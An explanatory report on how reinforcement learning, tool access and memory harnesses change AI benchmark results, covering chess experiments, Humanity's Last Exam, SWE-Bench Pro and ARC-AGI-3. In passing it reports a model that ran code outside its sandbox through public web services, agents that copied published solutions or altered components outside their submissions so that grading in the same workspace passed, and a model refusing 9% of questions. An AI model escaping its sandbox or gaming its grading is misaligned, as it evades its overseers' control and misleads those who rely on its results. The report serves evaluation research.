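Chess models have almost no general knowledge, so experiments on them can't show how reinforcement learning interacts with it. Unlike most requests to a language model, chess puzzles have one correct solution that can be checked exactly. The models also never use tools or external memory. Shen and colleagues caution against applying their numbers to language models.

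The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning could also differ in language because pretraining reaches diminishing returns at a different rate there than in chess. In the team's fits for chess, ten times as much pretraining data cuts the part of the loss caused by limited data by 79%, compared with 48% under an established estimate for language models. The findings on model size are also somewhat uncertain because the fine-tuning code mishandled long inputs, which hurt the smaller models most.

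To test the pattern outside chess, the team pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text. It took 14 versions of the model, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The versions with more pretraining scored higher at the same RL compute and improved faster. All 14 came from one run at one model size, and because most of the text was mathematical, the experiment can't show whether pretraining on general text would help reinforcement learning on mathematics as much.

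Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported a related result for programming in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It continued the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mostly programming data at three levels of compute, then applied identical reinforcement learning to each version. A lower loss predicted a higher reward after a fixed number of steps. Three versions are enough to suggest a trend, but too few to measure how its slope changes.

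Unlike the chess models, Cursor's larger model, Composer 2, improved in both its average score and its best score over several attempts during reinforcement learning. Programming tasks often have many acceptable solutions, which may leave more room for coverage to grow than a puzzle with a single answer does.

### Frontier training budgets

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement learning methods then made it worthwhile to scale up post-training. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, though it added only about 2% to total compute, while tripling pretraining would nearly triple the total.

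This is Epoch AI's main explanation for why OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, the first such drop between successive GPT models. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods reduced the pretraining needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. It says the estimate is rough, rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

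The saving doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to slower and more expensive experiments on larger models, the time needed to build good training tasks, and pressure from competitors. If so, the choice of a smaller base reflects what OpenAI could finish by August 2025 more than the best long-run split between pretraining and post-training. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. Even if the models share a base, comparing them doesn't separate the effects of better training data from those of longer reasoning.

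Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Once post-training takes half the compute budget, tripling post-training doubles the total, so developers can no longer scale it with little extra compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Some developers reached that point quickly. xAI says it ran the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, "at pretraining scale". Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reported that the model received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining that base. Cursor later said that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning.

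These shares are well above the 32% in the chess experiment, but they answer a different question. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on open models, so it didn't have to choose between pretraining a better base and doing more reinforcement learning. Its 85% also combines reinforcement learning with other additional training. And the chess budgets were tiny by comparison: the team's extrapolations stop at 10²¹ operations, while GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ for pretraining alone if it had kept to the earlier growth of the GPT series, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

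Any such split also leaves out most of the compute that developers use for research and development. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of this compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went to experiments, including those aimed at finding a reinforcement learning recipe that scales.

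## The same model with and without tools

The experiments so far all changed a model's weights. Researchers can also keep a trained model's weights fixed and vary only the tools it can call. A weakness of these comparisons is that a model with web access can sometimes find the test answers online.

### Why tool calls help

When a model calls a tool, the harness runs the request and adds the output to the context, and the model continues from there. The output includes any error messages, so if the model's code crashes, the model can correct it and try again.

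Suppose a user asks how many numbers from 1 to 9,999 are divisible by 7 or 11 but not both. Without tools, the model might count 1,428 multiples of 7, 909 multiples of 11 and 129 multiples of both, subtract the 129 once and answer 2,208. With tools, it can run a short program that tests every number and prints 2,079. If both results are in its context, the model can compare them and find that it should have subtracted the 129 twice.

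Programs suit exact calculation because a model's small errors compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 200-step calculation without a mistake in only 13% of attempts. If it writes a program instead, it only has to get a few lines right. Checking helps wherever testing an answer is easier than finding it, as in programming. A search tool supplies facts that the weights lack. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so it can learn about later events only from its context.

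### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, written to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick web search. Developers often report scores on it with tools, without tools, or both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, gives both scores for three models. The models can search the web, open pages and run code in the tests with tools, but can only reason in the tests without them.

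The table adds Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as listed on the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*. It also includes ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems taken from the abstracts of recent papers. The Opus 5 scores on ArXivMath come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The last column shows the factor by which tools multiplied the odds of a correct answer.

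| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 1.39 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 1.34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 1.29 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 1.19 |
| ArXivMath | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 1.06 |
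| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 1.46 |

Tools add 4 to 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The Mythos Preview gain includes some effect from external memory, because that model could compact its context every 50,000 tokens and use up to 3 million tokens in total. Anthropic limited Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to 1 million tokens without compaction.

The ArXivMath gains are too small to interpret. Anthropic ran each problem four times, for 196 attempts per condition, so tools gave Opus 5 one more correct attempt and Mythos 5.1 five more. Scores this high leave little room for improvement. Opus 5 had no room to improve on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, because a panel of three AI models judged all 24 solutions it wrote without tools to be correct.

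On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 gained less from tools than Fable 5 did. It beat Fable 5 by 3.1 points without tools but by only 1.2 points with them. If the gains from better weights and from tools had added, Fable 5.1 would have scored 66.9% with tools, or 66.7% if they had added in log-odds. It scored 65.0%, so the gains overlapped. One explanation is that the newer model already knew, or could work out, some answers that the older one had to look up.

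However, the shortfall is less than 2 points, and Anthropic changed the tools in the meantime. In internal tests, a model had used public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. Anthropic then limited the page-opening tool to addresses already in the conversation. The Opus 5 system card describes no such limit. If the older models' scores date from before the change, Fable 5.1's smaller gain may partly reflect a weaker tool.

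OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores with tools of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Fable 5.1, but none without tools, so it doesn't show how much tools add to Astra's score. Fable 5.1 scored above 57.2% even without tools, so better tools are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two models. A later model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 74.2% with tools, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but that roundup also gives no score without them.

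Such gaps shouldn't be filled with a score from elsewhere, because the scores with and without tools need to come from the same questions and the same evaluator. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company Artificial Analysis ran the exam on Fable 5 and got 53%, partly because the model refused 9% of the questions. Comparing that 53% with Anthropic's 63.8% would suggest that tools add almost 11 points, but Anthropic's own two scores differ by 6. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses a different one, HLE-Diamond, whose scores can't replace either score from the original exam.

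### When the tool finds the answer

Fable 5.1's gain of 4.1 points amounts to about 100 questions. If it had found answers on web pages that discuss the exam to 100 questions it would otherwise have missed, leakage would explain the whole gain. To guard against this, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam, has another model review every transcript for retrieved answers, and marks confirmed cases as wrong. These steps make it unlikely that leakage explains most of the gain, but a blocklist can only cover known pages.

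Leakage is easier to measure in programming, because a researcher can block the source of the answers and run the tasks again. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* while repairing a benchmark of 731 tasks from public code repositories. In each task, an agent must make a change that the repository's maintainers have already made, so the solution is often online. One leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-hosting site blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351.

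The other 114 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so open web access could have raised the model's score by up to 16 points. The actual gain may be smaller because some solved tasks would fail on any second attempt. The 237 results that held up show that a model that copies an answer may still be able to produce one itself.

Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the same benchmark. With leakage blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes. Random variation alone would not produce such a lopsided result, but the repair also changed the wording of some tasks.

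Leakage affects some models more than others. With network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. A tool's apparent benefit can therefore depend on how often a model looks for existing solutions, which has little to do with its programming skill.

Closing the network removed this route, but some agents that could not download a component then made a substitute or altered a stored copy, outside the code they submitted. Their submissions passed when graded in the same workspace but failed in a fresh one. Dan and colleagues now grade each submission in a fresh copy of the workspace and allow the agent to contact only the model itself. This can't remove solutions that the model memorised during training, but those are present with and without tools, so they distort the comparison less.

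To separate ability from leakage, researchers need to test a model under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool but the answer's source blocked, and with the tool and nothing blocked. The difference in scores between the first two is what the tool adds to the model's ability, and the difference between the last two is leakage. Published comparisons usually include only two of these conditions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, the blocked condition depends on how completely the blocklist covers sources of the answers.

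### Extra tools for a coding agent

An agent can't repair a code repository without tools to read and change files, so coding benchmarks have no condition entirely without tools. Dan and colleagues instead ran three open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) in three harnesses with different tools. The repaired benchmark has 642 tasks, and each model tried every task once in each harness. Mini-swe-agent offers a single tool, a command line, and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, without the time limit.

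| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The extra tools made almost no difference to accuracy for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of the six comparisons between harnesses for these two models was statistically significant, a 1.7-point difference between Pi and OpenCode with Kimi K3. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. A command line can already read, search and edit files, so specialised tools make those jobs more convenient but don't add new abilities.

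Inkling is the exception, with a solve rate 7.5 points lower with Pi than with OpenCode. The two harnesses offer similar kinds of tools, so the difference must lie in how they present those tools or handle the rest of the run. The stronger models may also have solved too many of the tasks for a difference to show. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 with mini-swe-agent, 41 with Pi and 45 with OpenCode, while Inkling solved 29, 21 and 32. Fifty-one tasks are too few to tell whether Kimi K3's lower score with Pi is a real difference.

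Across all the runs, the choice of harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a task was solved, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. The harness's small share applies only to harnesses that give the model a working command line. A harness that also changes what the model can remember may matter far more, as ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

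Token use changed much more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi, which has the richer set of tools, and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, though its accuracy may have been slightly lower with Pi. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens in every harness, so the saving depends on the model. The harnesses differ in both their tools and the 30-second limit, so the study can't show which of the two caused the saving.

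In the same study, agents that ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of solving the task, with the harness, programming language and length of run held constant. Doubling the odds would raise an 85% success rate to 92%. But agents chose whether to test, and an agent whose code is nearly finished may be more likely to reach a final test, so testing may not have caused all of the difference. In the median failed run, the agent wrote 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as in the median successful run with the same model and harness, so agents seldom failed because they gave up early.

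Two problems make the study's numbers slightly less reliable. Dan and colleagues graded these runs in the agent's own workspace, the method that had let altered components pass. In 13 runs, Pi or OpenCode also used a different version of Node from the grader's, which crashed the grader and counted against the model. Jarmak, reviewing research on coding agents, likewise finds that many apparent model failures come from other parts of the system.

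### Adding visual tools one layer at a time

Extra tools should help more when they do something the model can't do alone. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenVLHarness* with questions about images. Their harness offers nine tools, including tools for zooming in, locating objects, reading text, estimating distance, searching the web and running code. To find the average distance to each cabinet in a photograph, for example, the model can locate the cabinets with one tool, estimate depth with another and combine the results in a program.

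The team started from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and added the parts of the harness in turn. The scores are averages over four kinds of task, from three runs each.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Raw tools | 40.8 | 45.6 |
| Plus readable results and full descriptions of the tools | 44.2 | 48.8 |
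| Plus memory for data and web addresses | 44.9 | 49.1 |
| Plus memory for images | 47.1 | 52.5 |

Making the tools easier to use added nearly as much as the tools themselves. A raw tool might return the outline of an object as a string of code, which is of little use to the model. The improved version draws the outline on the picture and lists the coordinates. The improvements changed both the tools' output and their descriptions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

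Memory for images, which lets the model reopen an earlier picture or pass it to another tool, raised the totals by 2.2 and 3.4 points. (The paper's text gives 3.1 and 4.5, which doesn't match its own totals.) Memory was added after tools, and memory for tool results is of little use without them, so these gains don't show what memory would add alone. The experiment also didn't test all four combinations of tools and memory, which would be needed to tell whether their gains compound.

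Raw tools raised the smaller model's score on locating and counting objects from 27.5 to 41.7, but lowered its score on general questions about images from 58.0 to 52.4. The full harness brought the second score to only 59.8, 1.8 points above the model without tools. A model that can already see the answer gains little from a tool and can still misread the tool's output.

The full harness raised each of the eight tested models' average score across 22 benchmarks by 9.7 to 12.6 points. Stronger models didn't consistently gain less. GPT-6 Astra's average rose from 60.3 to 70.2, and it improved on every benchmark. On HLE-VL, the questions with images from Humanity's Last Exam, Astra rose from 49.1% to 56.1%, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna rose only from 27.6% to 27.9% with the same tools. Astra's 49.1% can't replace the score missing from OpenAI's table because it comes from a different set of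 questions.

Zhou and colleagues also had Kimi K3 classify 9,893 failures of the 8-billion-parameter model, and its classifications agreed with human judgement on 92 of 100 sampled cases. On locating and counting tasks, 75% of failures came from a tool that returned a wrong result. A better language model would not have fixed most of these directly, because a faulty detector needs replacing. On search tasks, the most common failure, at 49%, was not calling a needed tool, which developers can try to correct by training models to use tools.

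### More reasoning instead of tools

A tool may do work the model could have done by reasoning longer, or it may supply something that no amount of reasoning would produce. To distinguish these two cases, Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna at five levels of reasoning effort, with and without their harness, on more than 26,000 questions per level.

| Kind of task | No tools, medium effort | No tools, maximum effort | Full harness, medium effort |
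|---|---|---|---|
| Locating and counting objects | 25.4 | 27.2 | 43.7 |
| Visual search and research | 35.2 | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| General questions about images | 63.4 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Spatial reasoning | 57.7 | 61.5 | 64.2 |

In spatial reasoning, more effort recovered 3.8 of the 6.5 points that the tools added, so much of their benefit there was to save the model work it could do without them. In locating and counting objects, more effort recovered only 1.8 of 18.3 points, so the tools gave the model an ability it lacked. Leakage is an unlikely explanation for that gain because the model has to find the objects in the picture. The search tasks are harder to judge, because a search can supply facts that the model can't get by reasoning, but it can also turn up a page that contains the benchmark's answer.

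Across all 22 benchmarks, Luna averaged 56.5 with the harness at medium effort and 48.0 without tools at maximum effort. Model tokens cost $0.92 per 1,000 questions with the harness and $3.17 without tools, excluding the cost of running the tools.

Raising reasoning effort helped more with tools than without them. Going from low to maximum effort added 3.7 points without tools, from 44.3 to 48.0, and 10.2 points with the harness, from 49.9 to 60.1. If the separate gains from tools and effort had added up, in either points or log-odds, the final score would have been 53.6. Most of the extra gain came between low and medium effort. At low effort, the harness scored 2 points lower than no tools on spatial reasoning, which suggests that Luna needed some reasoning to choose tools and interpret their results.

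The result comes from one model and one run at each setting, and it depends on the harness. With Codex, which OpenAI built mainly for programming, Luna scored 36.9 at low effort and 48.6 at maximum effort, compared with 44.3 and 48.0 without tools. Someone who tested only Codex would have concluded that tools add almost nothing to visual reasoning.

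## The same model with and without memory on ARC-AGI-3

Researchers can test memory the same way they test tools, by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing how much of its earlier work it can see. The largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in another at the same reasoning setting.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games. Each shows a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. A player who forgets what a key did in an earlier level has to find out again.

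ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration set. It keeps 55 for testing commercial models (the semi-private set) and another 55 for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included only games that at least two of them could finish.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. For each level the agent finishes, it is

$$S=\min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

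where *h* is the number of actions that a fairly efficient first-time human player took and *a* is the agent's number. If the person needed 20 actions, an agent that needs 30 gets 44% and one that needs 40 gets 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so in a six-level game the first level is worth only 1/21 of the total, or 4.8%.

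Forgetting lowers the score a lot under this formula, because an agent that has to rediscover a rule takes extra actions and the squaring magnifies the loss. The score measures efficiency as well as success, so a tripled score doesn't mean that the agent finishes three times as many games.

### What the official harness kept and lost

ARC Prize chose a bare harness without tools for its official scores. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested those harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores from engineered harnesses mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who build them.

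In July 2026, the official harness gave the model the current board as text on each turn, along with the history of the game. The model reasoned privately and replied with an action and optional notes. The harness carried out the action, added the reply and the new board to the history, and discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model could therefore see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

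A board has 4,096 cells, so the history had room for at most about 42 boards. Even a short game can take more than 150 actions, so the opening levels would have disappeared long before the end. To keep an insight, the model had to write it in its visible reply and repeat it before that reply dropped out of the history. The original prompt mentioned that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a revised prompt explicitly invited the model to carry context forward.

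### OpenAI's test of two settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. The model also used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

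If Sol had finished the same levels both times, it would have needed only about 41% fewer actions to score 2.9 times as high, because the formula squares the ratio. But the gain also came from finishing more levels. In one game where no frontier model had passed the first level in the official harness, Sol solved all six levels.

OpenAI says that with reasoning retained, Sol spent less time on each action and followed more coherent strategies, and that compaction then improved the score further. The company evidently looked at retained reasoning separately, but it didn't publish the score for that step alone. The lower token count fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that keeps its earlier analysis doesn't have to repeat it on every turn.

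Comparisons with other models need care because the scores may come from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two of its own harnesses, testing each at six settings of reasoning effort. The Standard harness carries forward the model's notes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses retained reasoning and compaction for Astra.

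| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

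ARC Prize's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the model's scores with and without memory is 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high effort.

The gap between the two harnesses shrinks by more than half from low to max effort. Astra's score rises by 45 points in the Standard harness and hardly changes in the other. A model that reasons longer on each turn can work out again what it has lost, or write better notes for the next turn. In the Standard harness, Astra also cost more at low effort than at max, probably because it needed more turns.

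Astra's score without private reasoning doesn't fit the trend. It was 35.2%, compared with only 17.5% with a little private reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the way the harness works may be the cause. Without private reasoning, a model has to think in its visible reply, which the harness can carry to the next turn. At low effort, some of that thinking happens in private and the harness loses it, so the model can't use it later. Chance may also have contributed, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each configuration once.

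This table is weak evidence that reasoning effort and memory are substitutes. Effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness and almost nothing in the Provider Adapter harness, but Astra already scored 98.0% at low effort in the latter, so more effort could add at most 2 points. Comparing log-odds doesn't solve the problem. If scores are treated as success rates, going from low to max effort in the Standard harness multiplies the odds by 7.9. The same factor would raise 98.0% to 99.7%, which is 1.1 points above the actual Provider Adapter score of 98.6% at max effort. Noise could easily account for that gap, since the score in that harness was 1.3 points lower at max effort than at high effort.

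The number of actions would be a better measure when scores are near the maximum. At max effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. The scoring formula caps the reward for beating people, so this adds almost nothing to the score. Researchers could compare action counts across effort levels and harnesses to see whether memory still helps once the model solves everything.

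Other models have since scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. It gives one score per model without naming the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result.

### A complete log for a coding agent

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory more directly by keeping the tools the same. It starts with an ordinary coding agent that can read and write files and run Python, then adds a log in which the harness records every action, its result and the board that followed. The agent searches this log with code, so the log doesn't have to stay in its context window. The prompt is only about 30 lines long.

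GPT-5.5 played the 25 public games in OpenAI's Codex harness, with at most 500 actions per game. The main results are averages of five runs.

| Version of the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| No log, all tools, the agent's own files deleted after every call | 19.9% |
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |
| Log, file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, file reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, file reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
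| Log, all tools | 41.2% |
| Log, all tools, the agent's own files deleted after every call | 40.7% |

The log added 17 points to the score of an agent that already had the same tools and could keep notes in files. The notes added about 4 points without the log and almost nothing with it. The 17-point gain therefore reflects the advantage of a complete record over the notes the agent chose to save, not of memory over no memory. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the log added 15.7 to 21 points.

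The agent also needed a good way to search the log. With file reading alone, the agent that had the log scored 23.1%, slightly below the agent with all tools and no log. This suggests that memory and code execution may compound, but the two-by-two test also requires a score for an agent with file reading and no log, which the table lacks. If that score were above 5.9%, the combined gain from the log and the tools would exceed the sum of their separate gains. Below 5.9%, the gains would overlap. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% without tools in the official harness, but on different games and with its reasoning discarded, so that figure can't substitute for the missing score.

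The size of the context window mattered much less once the agent had the log. When Fox and colleagues made Codex compact its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, within the margin of error of its earlier score. The agent without the log scored steadily lower as the window shrank. Kimi K3 in a simpler harness showed the same pattern.

The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show everything the player needs to know. In g50t, for example, the player can rewind, which creates a "ghost" that repeats the earlier path and can hold a switch open. The agent has to coordinate several ghosts, and its log could exceed 320,000 lines. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the one without it averaged 34.2%. Both agents did well on sb26 and cd82, where the board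 largely shows how the puzzle works.

Fox and colleagues developed the method on public games, and two of the models they tested came out after those games did, so the absolute scores may be too high. This affects the comparison with and without the log less, because both agents use the same model. Fox and colleagues also found that the log helped outside ARC-AGI-3, in the dungeon game NetHack. It made only a modest difference in the first game, before there was much history to consult. When GPT-5.6 played five games in a row with the log kept throughout, its best score averaged 24.5% of the maximum, compared with 13.5% without the log.

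### Claude Opus 5 at 30% and at 100%

Two companies report much larger gains from their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. NVIDIA reports that the same model completed all 183 levels and scored 100.00% in its research system, AVO, which it presents as a rise from a 30% baseline.

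Both companies tested on the 25 public games, while the 30.16% is a score on the semi-private set. It is unclear which set is easier. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes the public games as "materially easier", but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder, and ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private set. The claim needs Opus 5's score on the public games in the official harness as a baseline, and neither company provides it.

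Reasoning effort also differs. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test the model only at high effort, while NVIDIA says it used a different setting. The public games had also been online for about four months when Anthropic released Opus 5, so the model's training data could have included them. ARC Prize excludes public scores from its official leaderboard and has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

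Both harnesses add tools along with memory. The Strands harness builds on PRO-LONG, with a game log, a command line, text search and file editing. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. AVO has persistent memory, can write and run code, and has a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. NVIDIA states that its experiment was not a controlled ablation and doesn't isolate memory's contribution, although in its subtitle it credits system design with lifting the model from 30% to 100%.

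The companies also have software to promote. Strands Agents publishes a kit for building agents, and its article presents the result as a demonstration of it. Neither company says how many full attempts it made before the one it reported, even though results vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.2% to 60.1% when Fox and colleagues took its best of five attempts at each game instead of the average.

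The results show that Opus 5 can finish every public game with suitable support. NVIDIA cites a third harness, VISTA, with which Opus 5 also completed all 183 levels. VISTA used pictures of the board where AVO used text, and Opus 5 took 7,542 actions with it, against 6,624 with AVO. Since Opus 5 completed every level with three quite different harnesses, the particular kind of memory probably matters less for this model than having some way to keep and use its history.

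### A missing ingredient or missing training conditions

OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the history and with summaries when a conversation grows too long, and that ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way. Such training does little to teach a model to write every important idea into its visible reply. The official harness tested Sol under conditions it had not trained for. On this reading, the 25-point gain measures how much that harness lowered Sol's score.

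If the explanation above is right, Astra's odd result without reasoning supports this interpretation. So does the gap at low effort, between 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other. A gap that large looks more like the effect of a model losing access to its own thinking than of memory making a weak model strong.

PRO-LONG provides the best evidence that memory also contributes to the gains. It tested GPT-5.5 in Codex with and without the log, so even the agent without the log used a harness that OpenAI designed for its models. The log still added 17 points. Strands' published code also supports this. It starts a new agent whenever the planned moves run out, so Opus 5 had to recover most of what it knew from files, and it still finished every game. A model can evidently make up for lost private reasoning if it has a complete record and the tools to search it.

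Withheld training conditions can explain much of the gain in OpenAI's test and in ARC Prize's table, but the gain from the log needs another explanation. OpenAI's result is also poor evidence of recent progress, because the company's products already used the two settings. Turning them on for the benchmark raised the score but did not make the model more capable for its users.

A two-by-two test of training and memory would need a second model, trained without retained reasoning but otherwise the same. No developer has published such a comparison on ARC-AGI-3.

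ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives all developers' models the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the context management its developer built for it. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, he accepts general settings that any customer can use if the evaluator states the settings and the cost, though he concedes that they make comparisons between developers less even.

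Human testers could remember their own reasoning, which the model could not do in the July harness. But they had no code interpreter or scratch pad, as the model did in PRO-LONG, so ARC Prize treats results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

### The near-zero scores of early 2026

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. The paper's revised table gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok-4.20. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at the time, so the ranking of models this close to zero means little.

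Scores then rose quickly without the Provider Adapter. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September in the Standard harness. A change of prompt wording probably explains at most a small part of this rise. Most of it must come from changes in the models, which could include better reasoning and better notes. However, Opus 5's score may include some help that Sol did not get. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

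ARC Prize also examined how the early models failed in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Coding agents first analyzed 160 replays and reasoning records, and people checked the findings. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how the game worked. In cd82, Opus 4.7 identified by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. The harness had not yet deleted anything by step 6, so a longer history could not have helped, although keeping the private reasoning might have.

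Memory can also preserve a mistake. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept acting on this belief in the second level, where doing so no longer worked, and never recovered. A complete log would have contained the evidence against the belief, but the model would have had to go back and question it.

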